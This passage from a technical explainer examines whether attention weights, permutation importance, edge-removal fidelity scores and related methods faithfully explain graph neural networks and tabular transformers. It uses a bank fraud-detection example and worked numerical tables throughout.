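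Some changes in the weights result only from normalising them to sum to 1. Account A's three neighbours have exponentiated scores of 7, 2 and 1. If a fraudster's new account becomes a fourth neighbour with an exponentiated score of 10, the old weights fall from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and the new account's weight is 0.5. In the first layer, the old neighbours must keep their order, because each score depends only on the features of the two accounts involved. In later layers, the accounts' representations have changed, so the order can change too.

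A more informative experiment ranked the edges by attention and deleted up to half of them. In the undisturbed graph, deleting the edges with the most attention harmed predictions more than deleting those with the least, so the ranking contained useful information. After an attack that injected new nodes, deleting the edges with the least attention improved the predictions of both GAT and GATv2. Those edges must have been influencing the predictions despite their low ranking. An investigator who used the chart to rule out low-ranked transfers would have missed them.

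As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose replacing the attention weights with new ones. Training keeps the new weights' top neighbours and the predictions close to the originals, and makes both resistant to small disturbances. With this change, the GAT's F1 score on Amazon-Photo was 0.87 before the interference and 0.86 after it. This is a large gain in robustness, which might be reason enough for a bank to use the method. The method does less to guarantee faithfulness, because it takes the original network's top neighbours as the standard. If those neighbours were not the influential ones, the new weights preserve the error and make it more stable.

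### Removing attention heads

Graph transformers produce more weights than GATs, since each head can have one for every pair of nodes. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* combines these weights across heads and layers into a single graph of how information flows between nodes. Chakraborty and Minary (2025), in *DARTS-GT*, object that such methods only describe patterns in the attention and never test whether the prediction depends on them.

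One experiment tests attention heads by removing them one at a time. For each graph in the test data, it sets one head's output to zero, leaves the rest of the network unchanged and recomputes the loss. If the loss rises, the head was improving the prediction for that graph, and if it falls, the head was making the prediction worse. The procedure is similar to permutation importance, which also requires no retraining, but it disrupts a head instead of a feature column. It changes more than shuffling attention weights does, because it removes the messages along with the weights.

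Chakraborty and Minary found that the heads with the most striking attention patterns weren't necessarily the ones that mattered to the prediction. Heads that spread their attention widely over a graph could be irrelevant, and heads with sparse patterns could be decisive.

Removing heads one at a time has the same weakness as refitting a model with duplicate columns. Suppose two heads detect the same fraud pattern and each adds 4 to the log-odds that an account is a mule, with nothing else affecting the prediction. For a real mule, the loss is:

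| Heads removed | Log-odds of fraud | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.018 |
| Both | 0 | 0.693 |

Removing one attention head at a time can make each head look almost useless, even though together the heads provide the whole prediction. Removing pairs or groups would reveal their joint contribution, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads.

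Replacing a head's output with zero can also be misleading. If a head adds roughly the same amount for every graph, later layers will have been trained with that amount present. Setting the output to zero then disrupts the network, even though the output does not help distinguish one graph from another. Replacing it with its average over many graphs would avoid this error, much as shuffling a column keeps the column's average unchanged.

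To identify important nodes in a graph, Chakraborty and Minary take the five most important heads for that graph and list the 10% of nodes that receive the most attention from each. They call the average overlap between these lists "focus". A high value means that the important heads attend to the same part of the graph. But the removal test only shows that the heads matter. The method still selects nodes by their attention weights, so a bank using it to identify suspicious accounts would need to test those accounts separately, by changing their features or removing their transfers.

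## Permuting node features and removing edges in a graph network

The bank's attention chart doesn't include account age, but the analysts can shuffle the ages and see how much worse the graph network predicts, as they would for the trees. In a graph, the shuffle changes both an account's own value and the values that reach it from its neighbours, while in a table it changes only the account's own value.

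### Own values and neighbours' values

Call the account whose prediction we want to test the target. Shuffling ages at the target alone measures how much the network relies on the target's own age. Shuffling them only at its neighbours measures reliance on the neighbours' ages, and shuffling them at all nodes measures the two together. Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2025), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, shuffle at all nodes:

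importance of feature m = accuracy with the real features − accuracy with feature m shuffled over all nodes

They average this over several shuffles and measure accuracy on validation nodes, whose labels the network did not train on.

Suppose a network's output is half the target's own value plus half the mean of its four neighbours' values. Every value has variance 1, the replacement values are independent draws, and the loss is the squared change from the original output. The average losses are:

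| Where the values change | Original values independent | All five original values identical |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours only | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Target and neighbours | 0.625 | 1.3125 |
| Target and neighbours, all given one shared new value | – | 2 |

With independent values, the squared difference between an old value and a new one averages 2. Changing the target's value moves the output by half the difference, so the score is ¼ × 2 = 0.5. Changes at four neighbours partly cancel, so the square of their mean averages 2/4 = 0.5, and the score is ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125. The target's score is four times as large, even though the network gives equal weight to the target and to the neighbours as a group. With 40 neighbours, it would be 40 times as large. A low neighbour score for a busy account may therefore come from averaging, even if the network relies heavily on the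 neighbours as a group.

Testing the target alone takes more work, because every account is also a neighbour of other accounts. In a two-layer network, information travels across two transfers, so the analysts can change several targets in one run if they are at least three transfers apart. Information about the target's age can also pass to a neighbour and back, and the target-only score includes this effect.

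The same idea works for a single prediction. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) replaces a feature with values sampled from the training data and records how far the probability of the correct class falls on average. It samples equally from each class so that the largest class doesn't supply nearly all the replacements. For the bank, half the replacement ages would come from mules, although mules are rare, so the score would compare the account with a mix of customers unlike the bank's actual mix.

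### How homophily changes the scores

Connected accounts often have similar ages, for instance because a fraud ring opened them all in the same week. The last column of the table shows the extreme case of this homophily, in which all five accounts share the value x. The mean of four new neighbour values has a variance of ¼, so its squared distance from x averages 1 + ¼ = 1.25. Because this mean makes up half the output, the output's squared error averages a quarter of that, or 0.3125. When the target's value changes too, the new output has a variance of ¼ + 1/16 = 0.3125, and its squared distance from x averages 1.3125. This is more than 0.5 + 0.3125, the sum of the errors from the two separate changes, because both halves of the output replace the same x and their errors are therefore positively correlated.

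The network is the same in both columns, but shuffling the feature everywhere gives a score of 0.625 in one and 1.3125 in the other. A feature whose values cluster in the graph can therefore rank above one whose values are scattered, even if the network gives both the same weight.

Even a score of 1.3125 understates the effect of a realistic change. Drawing a new value independently for each of the five similar accounts produces an unlikely mixture, and the values partly average out. This is the graph version of the extrapolation problem in tables. Giving all five accounts the same new value keeps them alike and raises the score to 2.

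Homophily also hides whether the network uses the target or its neighbours. Suppose a second network outputs only the target's own value and a third outputs only the neighbours' mean. When all five values are identical, both make the same predictions as the first network. Shuffling everywhere gives the second network a score of 2 and the third a score of 1.25, while the shared replacement gives all three a score of 2. Shuffling the values separately can distinguish the networks, but only by testing them on neighbourhoods that don't occur in the data.

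So far the homophily has been in the feature. Homophily in the labels can have the opposite effect, according to Navarro and colleagues' analysis of graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which average neighbours with weights fixed by the numbers of connections. If connected nodes nearly always belong to the same class, the graph already contains much of the answer, and losing a feature may cost little accuracy. To see how much features and edges each contribute, Navarro and colleagues trained networks on altered versions of several datasets. PubMed is a citation network and Photo a network of products that customers buy together:

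| Input to the network | Accuracy on PubMed | Accuracy on Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Real features, real graph | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| Real features, no graph | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Random noise as features, real graph | 76.2% | 89.9% |
| Real feature rows shuffled among nodes, real graph | 47.4% | 66.8% |
| Real features, random graph | 67.1% | 30.5% |

On the Photo dataset, replacing every feature with noise lowered performance by only four points. The noise probably identified individual nodes, which let the network learn which part of the graph each class occupies. The comparison is between different trained networks, so it doesn't show that a network trained on the real features ignores them.

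How much accuracy a network loses also depends on its design. *On Node Features for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) shuffled whole feature rows among nodes and found that GraphSAGE lost the most accuracy. GraphSAGE processes a node's own representation separately from its neighbours'.

### Choosing what to shuffle

A bank's graph may contain merchants and cash machines as well as customer accounts. Shuffling feature values only within each node type keeps a cash machine from receiving a customer's age, and shuffling them only within each month keeps an account from receiving a transfer count typical of another season.

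When data are structured in time and space, a feature sometimes has to be shuffled in stages. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) permutes a feature first over time and then over weather stations and ensemble members, which are parallel runs of the forecast. Each station's identifier therefore still appears equally often every day, whereas a shuffle over the whole dataset could assign one station's identifier to half the stations on the same day.

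Setting a feature to zero is simpler than shuffling it, but zero may be a meaningful value. For example, an account age of zero means a brand-new account, probably the riskiest kind. Navarro and colleagues compared the two methods by retraining networks on the features that each method ranked highest. On Cora, networks retrained on the top 2% of features reached 79.2% accuracy with the shuffling ranking and 76.1% with the zeroing ranking, compared with 85.8% with all features. Zeroing also did worse than shuffling on three small graphs of university web pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes.

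Keeping training and test data apart is harder in a graph than in a table. The analysts should measure the rise in error only on test accounts, but those accounts may have training accounts as neighbours. If the network has memorised the training accounts, shuffling their ages disrupts what it memorised as well as any general pattern it learned. Testing on a graph from a later period, or from a separate region with no shared accounts, reduces this problem. Replacement values should also come from the test period, and a column such as the share of counterparties already flagged should use only flags that the bank had at the time. If the analysts use validation accounts to choose features, they also need a third set of accounts to measure the final accuracy.

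To preserve homophily, analysts can replace the ages in a whole neighbourhood at once. For each target account, they pick a donor account with the same number of neighbours and copy the ages of the donor and its neighbours onto the target and its neighbours. This is a realistic version of the shared value in the example. Because neighbourhoods overlap, they have to do this one target at a time. Accounts with many neighbours may have no good donor. The copied ages can also clash with the other columns, so the method removes only one source of impossible inputs.

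### Measuring fidelity by removing edges

Edges have no column to shuffle, so the usual test deletes them. An explanation here is a set of top-scored edges, whether the scores come from GATT, a gradient or another method. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the label:

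Fid+ = average of [ P(whole graph) − P(graph without the explanation) ]

Fid− = average of [ P(whole graph) − P(explanation alone) ]

A good explanation should have a high Fid+, because the prediction depends on the selected edges, and a Fid− near zero, because those edges alone are enough to reproduce it. Some papers report the difference, Fid+ − Fid−.

Account A from the attention example, whose fraud score was 0.37, shows how the two can conflict. Using the raw score instead of a probability gives:

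| Explanation | Score without it | Fid+ | Score with it alone | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour (largest weight) | 1.00 | −0.63 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Third neighbour (largest contribution) | −0.03 | 0.40 | 4.00 | −3.63 |

The third neighbour clearly scores best on Fid+. It also scores best on Fid− if lower is always better, but a score of 4 is far from the original 0.37. Using absolute differences in Fid− would rank the first neighbour best.

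Removing an edge can also mean two different things. For the scores in the table, we delete a transfer and let the other weights grow. If we instead set the first neighbour's message to zero and keep the weights fixed, A's score falls to 0.30. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) prove in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the two operations give the same result in a network that simply sums its neighbours' messages, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN). The results can differ in GCNs and GATv2, where removing one edge changes the weights of the others.

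To see whether this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradient as the input moves in small steps from a baseline to its real value. They built one ranking for deletion and another for silencing, then tested each ranking with both kinds of removal. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better on the kind of removal it was built for. An explanation method can therefore score higher in a comparison because it happens to be based on the same definition of removal as the evaluation. With GNNExplainer, the same pattern appeared in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings.

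*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes another kind of removal, in which evaluators set the features of the explanation's nodes to zero. The edges remain, so messages from other nodes can still pass through. The paper compares explanations only when they contain the same share of the edges, since deleting 50 transfers will usually change more than deleting five.

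The names don't clear this up because papers use them inconsistently. Di Mauro and colleagues call Fid+ necessity, whereas *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives sufficiency as another name for it. A report needs to state the formula, the kind of removal, the class and whether the output is a probability or a raw score. It should also state whether removing a link blocks messages in both directions.

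Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that with more than one graph convolution layer, the output is not even locally linear in the edges, which further limits scores for single edges. For example, if account C's data reach A only through B, deleting either the transfer between C and B or the one between B and A blocks them, so adding the two deletion scores counts C's contribution twice.

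### Why removal creates unfamiliar graphs

MUTAG is a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Researchers attribute the mutations to a group of atoms, NO₂, which has two bonds, while a whole molecule has about 20. If we keep only those two bonds, the network receives a fragment unlike anything in its training data, so its prediction may change even if it was based on that group. Removing the group and keeping the rest can cause the same problem.

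In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found evidence of this inside a network trained on MUTAG. Its internal representations of explanatory fragments from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. They also tested scores of the Fid− kind on data with known answers. In BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house shape or a five-node ring, randomly chosen edges scored best. In a dataset of digit images turned into graphs, a deliberately wrong explanation that reversed the known answer scored best.

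Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, made small changes to a node's features and edges and measured how much predictions on the masked graph differed from those on the full graph. Random edges did as well as established explanation methods on this test, and sometimes better.

One remedy is to remove fewer edges. Zheng and colleagues remove edges at random from the part under test, so that the altered graphs stay closer to real ones. Another remedy is to train the network on the reduced graphs before evaluating it.

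### Retraining on the chosen edges

Amara and colleagues removed the top-scored edges from both training and test graphs, continued training the network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed edges contained information that the network couldn't get from the rest of the graph. Many scoring methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better than choosing edges at random. But if several edges carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, much as a duplicate column scores zero when the model is refitted without it.

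Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, evaluate attribution methods with two tests that retrain the network from random weights. RoMie trains a network on graphs that contain only the edges ranked most important, and RoLie trains one on graphs that contain only the edges ranked least important. Both tests measure accuracy on the original, complete test graphs. A good attribution method should give high accuracy when the network is trained on a small share of top-ranked edges and low accuracy when it is trained on the remaining edges. The results for the top 30%, for instance, should be compared with those for the bottom 70%.

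If the new network predicts well, the edges it trained on were informative. Bad predictions are inconclusive, because they could also result from poor training or from the difference between the reduced training graphs and the complete test graphs.

Rezaei and colleagues tested four explanation methods on synthetic, biological and social-network data. GNNExplainer performed about as well as random edges in most experiments. PGExplainer, which trains a small network to choose edges, picked out both shapes in BA-2Motifs for a GCN but missed one of them for a GIN. When the researchers added a third shape, PGExplainer did no better than random even for the GCN. They conclude that these tests can show which method is best only for a particular dataset, network and number of edges.

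They also found that accuracy after deleting edges can be misleading. Nodes that lose all their connections keep their features, and a network can classify a molecule from its unconnected atoms. With few edges left, removing the isolated nodes cut accuracy from 65% to 17% on one biochemical dataset and from 85% to 65% on another, so the earlier accuracy had little to do with the chosen edges.

Like refitting importance, these tests describe a new network better than the one the investigators want to understand. In one of their own experiments, for example, Rezaei and colleagues trained a GIN and a GCN on the top 30% of edges chosen to explain a GIN. The GCN was far more accurate, so the edges carried information that the GIN made little use of.

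The models in these tests classify whole graphs, so each graph has its own explanation. The bank has one large graph, in which a transfer may be unimportant for one account and decisive for another. Deleting the transfer from the training data would affect both accounts, so the analysts would have to decide which account's explanation to use.

### Saliency edges against random edges

A benchmark published in May 2026 works with predictions for single nodes, as a bank would. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, include explanations as one of five tests of graph models. For each test node, they rank the edges within two steps by gradient saliency, meaning how steeply the output responds to each edge, and take the top 10%. They then combine the two fidelity measures in a harmonic mean:

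score = 2 · Fid+ · (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

The lift is the score of a set of edges minus the score of an equally large random set, multiplied by 100. If the saliency edges have a Fid+ of 0.40 and a Fid− of 0.10, their score is 0.55. If the random edges have a Fid+ of 0.05 and a Fid− of 0.30, their score is 0.09, and the lift is about 46 points.

Averaged over eight datasets, the pretrained graph model GFT had the largest lift, at 31.3. GraphSAGE had a lift of 27.2, a second pretrained model had 24.3, and the other five models had 14.0 or less. The GAT's lift was 11.3 on Cora and 3.4 on CiteSeer, another citation network.

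Guo and colleagues conclude that an available explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one. But the lift can also be small because the network relies almost entirely on a node's own features, so that removing any 10% of the edges changes little. If Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.02, the score is 0.04 for saliency edges and random edges alike, however well saliency has ranked the tiny effects. The benchmark also leaves it unclear whether a prediction changes because the removed edges mattered or because the resulting graph is unfamiliar to the network. It tests gradients, not attention weights, so the bank can't use the GAT result to judge its own chart. The bank could still compare its chart with random transfers in the same way, and if the chart did no better, it would be a poor guide for investigators.

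### Feature profiles for a whole class

Edge tests still leave account age without a score for fraud as a whole. GRAFT, from Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, ranks the features that a graph network uses for each class:

1. Pick ten nodes of the class, starting with the most typical and then repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. The network's internal representations determine which nodes are alike.
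2. Score each node's features with integrated gradients, starting from a baseline of all zeros.
3. Average the absolute scores over the ten nodes and rank the features.
4. Optionally, have a language model turn the top 15 features into a written rule.

In symbols, the second step gives feature i of a node the score

x(i) × average gradient of the class score with respect to x(i), as the node's features grow from zero to their real values

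This formula changes only the chosen node's own row, so it measures reliance on the node's own features. A feature that matters only at the neighbours would score zero. The absolute values also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the class score. For account age, the zero baseline again means a brand-new account. Sahoo and Mishra consider zero natural for word counts, where it means the word is absent, but warn that it may work less well for continuous features.

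In their main test, Sahoo and Mishra add an artificial shortcut, a yes/no column that is on for 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others. They then retrain the network and check where the column ranks in that class's profile. It ranked in the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. This is encouraging for a bank that wants to catch a network relying on a shortcut, such as a branch code that happens to mark old fraud cases. It isn't strong evidence of faithfulness, though, because ranking features by how common they are in the class would also find the added column, as they acknowledge.

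A second test keeps only the top 20 features per class. Sahoo and Mishra call the resulting accuracy Fid−, so here a higher value is better. On Cora, a GCN scored 0.793 with GRAFT's features, 0.773 with the most common features and 0.153 with random ones. On a network of computer-science co-authors, the most common features scored slightly higher than GRAFT's (0.924 against 0.903). A high score shows that the chosen features predict the class, but features ranked without using the model can score nearly as high.

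The profiles also vary between training runs. Sahoo and Mishra trained each network with five random seeds, which also changed the data split. They then compared pairs of top-20 feature lists by dividing the number of features both lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.90 for GCNs on Cora but 0.11 for GATs on CiteSeer, or about four shared features out of 20. A bank that retrained its GAT could get a largely different list of reasons for fraud, so it should compare profiles from several training runs before acting on one.

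## Attention rankings beside tree and permutation rankings on the same table

Some networks, unlike the bank's graph network, treat each column of a table as a node, so attention runs between columns such as account age and the number of senders. These networks need only the table that the trees use, and their attention weights can rank the same features that MDI and permutation importance rank.

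Li, Cui and colleagues (2019) built Fi-GNN, an early network of this kind, to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. It connects every column to every other and learns a softmax weight for each connection, which they interpret as the importance of the interaction between the two columns. The score behind each weight has the same form as the original GAT's, so within one row of the table every column ranks the others in the same order. A large weight from account age to the number of senders is therefore poor evidence of a special link between them.

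Many other neural networks for tables are transformers. They turn each column's value into a vector, add one more vector for the label, and let all the vectors attend to each other. The prediction usually comes from the label's final vector.

### From an attention map to a ranking

A map of attention weights has one row for each attending item, and there are several ways to reduce it to one score per column. Suppose a network for the bank has this map:

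| Attending item | Account age | Senders | Pass-through share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Senders | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Pass-through share | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Label | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

*TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) uses the label's row, which here ranks account age first (0.40), the pass-through share second (0.30) and senders last (0.10). *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the attention between features. It leaves out the extra summary vector, sets the diagonal to zero, rescales each row to add up to one, and scores each feature by the attention it receives. On the bank's map, this method would reverse the ranking, with senders receiving 0.8 on average from the other two columns, the pass-through share 0.5 and account age 0.2.

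The right choice depends on how the network makes its prediction. The skin-lesion model averages the final vectors of all the features, so every feature's row matters. If the prediction comes only from the label's vector, the other rows of the last layer can't affect it.

Attention rankings also depend on the layer. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) examined TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts new rows from labelled ones without further training. The test table had two informative columns and otherwise random ones. In layer 3, attention went mainly to the label. It spread across the columns in the middle layers, and by layer 12 it had settled on the two informative ones. Kolberg and colleagues average attention weights over all layers, heads and rows of a related model. They acknowledge that the weights vary a lot across layers, heads and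 rows, but expect the most important features to stand out in many of them.

### Self-attention, forests and ReliefF

Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, compared attention rankings directly with established ones. Their network calculates softmax(Wx + b) for each row x of the table, which gives every column a weight, and multiplies each column's value by its weight. They tried three ways of ranking the columns:

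1. Average the weights over all rows.
2. Average them only over rows that the network predicts correctly.
3. Ignore the rows and apply softmax to the diagonal of W, which holds the effect of each column's value on its own weight.

The first two gave very similar rankings. The third can miss a column altogether. For example, account age can have a diagonal entry of zero even if a large constant in b gives it most of the attention in every row.

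Škrlj and colleagues compared the attention rankings with rankings from a random forest, mutual information (a measure of each feature's own association with the outcome) and ReliefF. ReliefF, which needs no predictive model, gives a feature a high score if its values differ between similar rows of different classes but not between similar rows of the same class. They measured how similar two rankings were by comparing their top features at every possible list length, taking the sizes of the scores into account. Overall, the attention rankings were most similar to each other and to ReliefF's. Among the attention rankings, the diagonal version's was closest to the random forest's.

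Each ranking was also tested by training a logistic regression on its top features. On a leukemia dataset with 7,070 genes, the attention ranking beat the others by more than 15%, but there were only 77 patients, so each of the ten test folds held seven or eight. ReliefF did best on a set of speech recordings and on a synthetic dataset designed to test feature selection. These results indicate which rankings find features useful to a logistic regression, but not whether the attention network relied on the same features.

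### Rankings of the census data

Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, ranked the 14 features of the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income, as in Zhou and Hooker's census example. They averaged each score over ten splits of the data. LIME, one of the methods, fits a simple model to the predictions around a single row. Some of the ranks were:

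| Feature | XGBoost | Permutation | LIME | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Relationship | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Marital status | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Age | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Education, as a number | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Capital loss | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Occupation | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sampling weight | 12 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Education, as a category | 14 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

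Across all 14 features, the attention ranks have a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with both the XGBoost and permutation importance ranks, 0.79 with LIME's and 0.58 with SHAP's. XGBoost's ranks have a correlation of 0.76 with SHAP's, so attention is about as close to the XGBoost ranking as SHAP is. Raieli and colleagues take the general agreement as support for using attention as an importance score. However, they don't specify which model they shuffled features for in permutation importance or explained with SHAP and LIME, so some differences between the rankings may come from different models rather than different scores.

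Their synthetic experiment has a similar problem. It used 1,000 rows and 100 features, ten of them informative, and made the classes progressively harder to separate. Attention distinguished the informative features from the noise better than XGBoost's own score or SHAP did. But the attention weights came from the new network and the SHAP values from XGBoost, whose accuracy fell more sharply as the task got harder. Attention's advantage may therefore come from the network it was part of rather than from attention being a better way to explain a model.

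Raieli and colleagues also removed the features with the most attention, one at a time, and retrained the network. Accuracy dropped sharply, so those features carried information about the classes. Like refitting importance, this test gives stronger evidence about the data than about the original network.

### Rankings that experts find sensible

*GARNN* (Piao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares graph attention with tree importance for predictions of blood glucose in people with diabetes. The inputs are earlier glucose readings, meals, insulin doses and other variables. At each time step, the network connects all the variables in a graph and applies GAT or GATv2. A recurrent layer then combines the time steps. On one dataset, the GATv2 version's root mean squared error was 19.0 mg/dL, compared with 22.5 for XGBoost.

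Piao and colleagues compared their network's attention ranking with XGBoost's average gain, and with SHAP and LIME scores for the same network. Attention, XGBoost and SHAP consistently emphasised past glucose, as a clinician would expect. LIME often didn't, even though it was applied to the same network as SHAP. The attention ranking also gave more weight to the time of day, especially in two datasets with less frequent readings. Piao and colleagues consider this medically sensible because glucose follows daily habits.

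Piao and colleagues do not use the attention weight itself as their importance score. They remove the LeakyReLU from the formula and keep only the part that depends on the variable receiving the attention, which gives one ranking for every attending variable. For GATv2, this can discard what the newer design adds. In the earlier GATv2 example, where each account favoured the neighbour most like itself, the two differences in the formula cancel without the LeakyReLU, and both neighbours score zero. Piao and colleagues prove that the change makes little difference if the learned parameters are small, but the example's parameters are not small.

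Other studies also compare attention rankings with expert knowledge. The skin-lesion model assigned high attention to the lesion's location and to whether it had grown or itched. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) rank genes by the attention that the label gives them, averaged over the test rows only. In breast cancer data, their top genes included some from PAM50, a gene set that defines the cancer subtypes the model had to predict. They note that this overlap shows agreement with the definition of the labels, not independent biological validation. On synthetic tables with known informative features, their ranking recovered those features about as well as the ranking from Kolberg and colleagues' model.

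These tests measure plausibility, so a faithful ranking would fail them if, for example, a glucose network relied too heavily on a faulty sensor.

### Can attention recover a known graph?

Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, generated tables with a known structure, so they did not have to rely on expert judgement. Each table had ten columns, one of which was the target. In the true graph, an edge joins two columns if each still helps to predict the other when the remaining eight are known. Three of the tables followed a joint normal distribution, and three came from chains of nonlinear functions with added noise.

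They trained four networks to predict the target: Fi-GNN, a transformer called FT-Transformer, and two further graph models, INCE and T2G-Former. INCE has its own formula for interactions. For the other three, they turned the attention weights into a graph as follows:

1. Average the weights over the test rows, heads and layers.
2. Set each column's weight on itself to zero.
3. Divide each row by its largest remaining weight.

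They then used the AUC to measure how well the scores rank true edges above pairs of columns without an edge. For comparison they used BDgraph, a statistical method that estimates the graph directly but can only model linear relationships. With 4,000 training rows, the results were:

| Table | FT-Transformer | Fi-GNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
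| Normal 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Normal 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Nonlinear 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Nonlinear 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

On average, the four networks scored close to 0.5, which is what random guessing would give. Using more data, up to 100,000 rows, didn't help, although Dubbeldam and colleagues tested only two of the tables at that size and didn't tune the networks. On the normal data, BDgraph recovered the graph almost perfectly, so the rows contained enough information to find it.

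The averages obscure large differences in results among the nonlinear tables. FT-Transformer and INCE did better than BDgraph on the first, while FT-Transformer and Fi-GNN did clearly worse than guessing on the second. Ten columns form only 45 pairs, so chance alone can move the AUC by about 0.1, and three graphs of each kind are too few to establish when attention ranks true edges above non-edges and when it reverses that order.

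The way the weights become a graph may also lower the scores. For example, if a column is unrelated to all the others, the network might correctly learn to give it a weight of 0.97 on itself and at most 0.02 on any other column. Step 3 then divides by 0.02, so the unrelated column gets an edge with the maximum score of 1. Fi-GNN also has no node for the target, so Dubbeldam and colleagues gave all the target's edges a score of zero. This puts Fi-GNN at a disadvantage whenever the target has more than its share of true edges.

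### The structure of the data and the workings of the model

Even with a perfect conversion, the test would measure whether attention reveals how the columns are related in the data, and a network can predict well without learning those relationships. On the first normal table, FT-Transformer explained 79.8% of the target's variance and BDgraph 79.9%, yet FT-Transformer's AUC for edges was 0.49.

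An example adapted from Dubbeldam and colleagues shows how this can happen. Three columns form a chain, x₀ – x₁ – x₂, and x₂ is the target. Once we know x₁, x₀ adds nothing, so the best possible network uses only x₁. Its attention might produce these scores:

| Pair | True edge? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | Yes | 0.9 |
| x₀ and x₂ | No | 0.2 |
| x₀ and x₁ | Yes | 0.1 |

One of the two true edges scores higher than the pair without an edge, and the other scores lower, so the AUC is 0.5. But the attention describes the network correctly, because the network can predict the target without the link between x₀ and x₁. Training rewards only good predictions of the target, and many of the edges in a ten-column graph don't involve the target. A test that used only the target's edges would be closer to the purpose of a feature ranking.

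Dubbeldam and colleagues also retrained the networks with attention allowed only along the true edges. With 1,000 rows of the first nonlinear table, this raised INCE's R² from 0.62 to 0.69. With 4,000 rows, it rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, and Fi-GNN hardly benefited. Supplying the true edges can therefore help a network when data are scarce, but the network may not learn them on its own.

They conclude that nobody should use the learned interactions to interpret or explain the data. This is good advice for a bank that wants to learn which of its columns are related, and a statistical graphical model would be a better starting point than an attention map. The experiments don't show whether the maps misrepresent the networks, because they don't compare the attention weights with the effect of changing a column in the trained network.

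### What agreement between two rankings proves

Two rankings can agree because the data contain a few strong predictors that almost any model would use. Capital gain ranks first or second in four of the five census rankings above. Even a model-free ranking, such as one based on mutual information, might put it near the top. Attention could rank it highly by responding to strong associations in the data, whether or not the rest of the network used them.

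Rankings can also agree in placing an informative feature low. All five rank the categorical education column 13th or 14th, although the numerical column records the same level of schooling. The models may well make little use of the categorical column, so the scores could be faithful to them. It would still be wrong to conclude from this agreement that the column contains no information about income.

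A high correlation between attention's ranking and another method's is weaker evidence than it seems that attention shows which features the network relies on. Attention's ranking of the census features has a correlation of 0.78 with XGBoost's. Even if XGBoost's ranking had a correlation of 0.9 with the true ranking of how much the attention network relies on each feature, attention's correlation with that true ranking could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. There is also no strong reason to expect a correlation of 0.9, since XGBoost is a different model and may use different features.

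Disagreement between rankings is just as hard to interpret. XGBoost ranks relationship first and marital status fourth, while attention ranks marital status second and relationship fifth. The two columns overlap heavily, because a person recorded as a husband or wife is also recorded as married. Each ranking may therefore be accurate for its own model, as with the bank's duplicated sender columns.

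The numerical education column is more suspicious because it ranks second for permutation importance and SHAP but seventh for attention. The network may get the same information from other columns, or it may rely on this one through a small attention weight on a large message. Shuffling the column in the attention network would help distinguish these explanations, which more forest rankings could not do.

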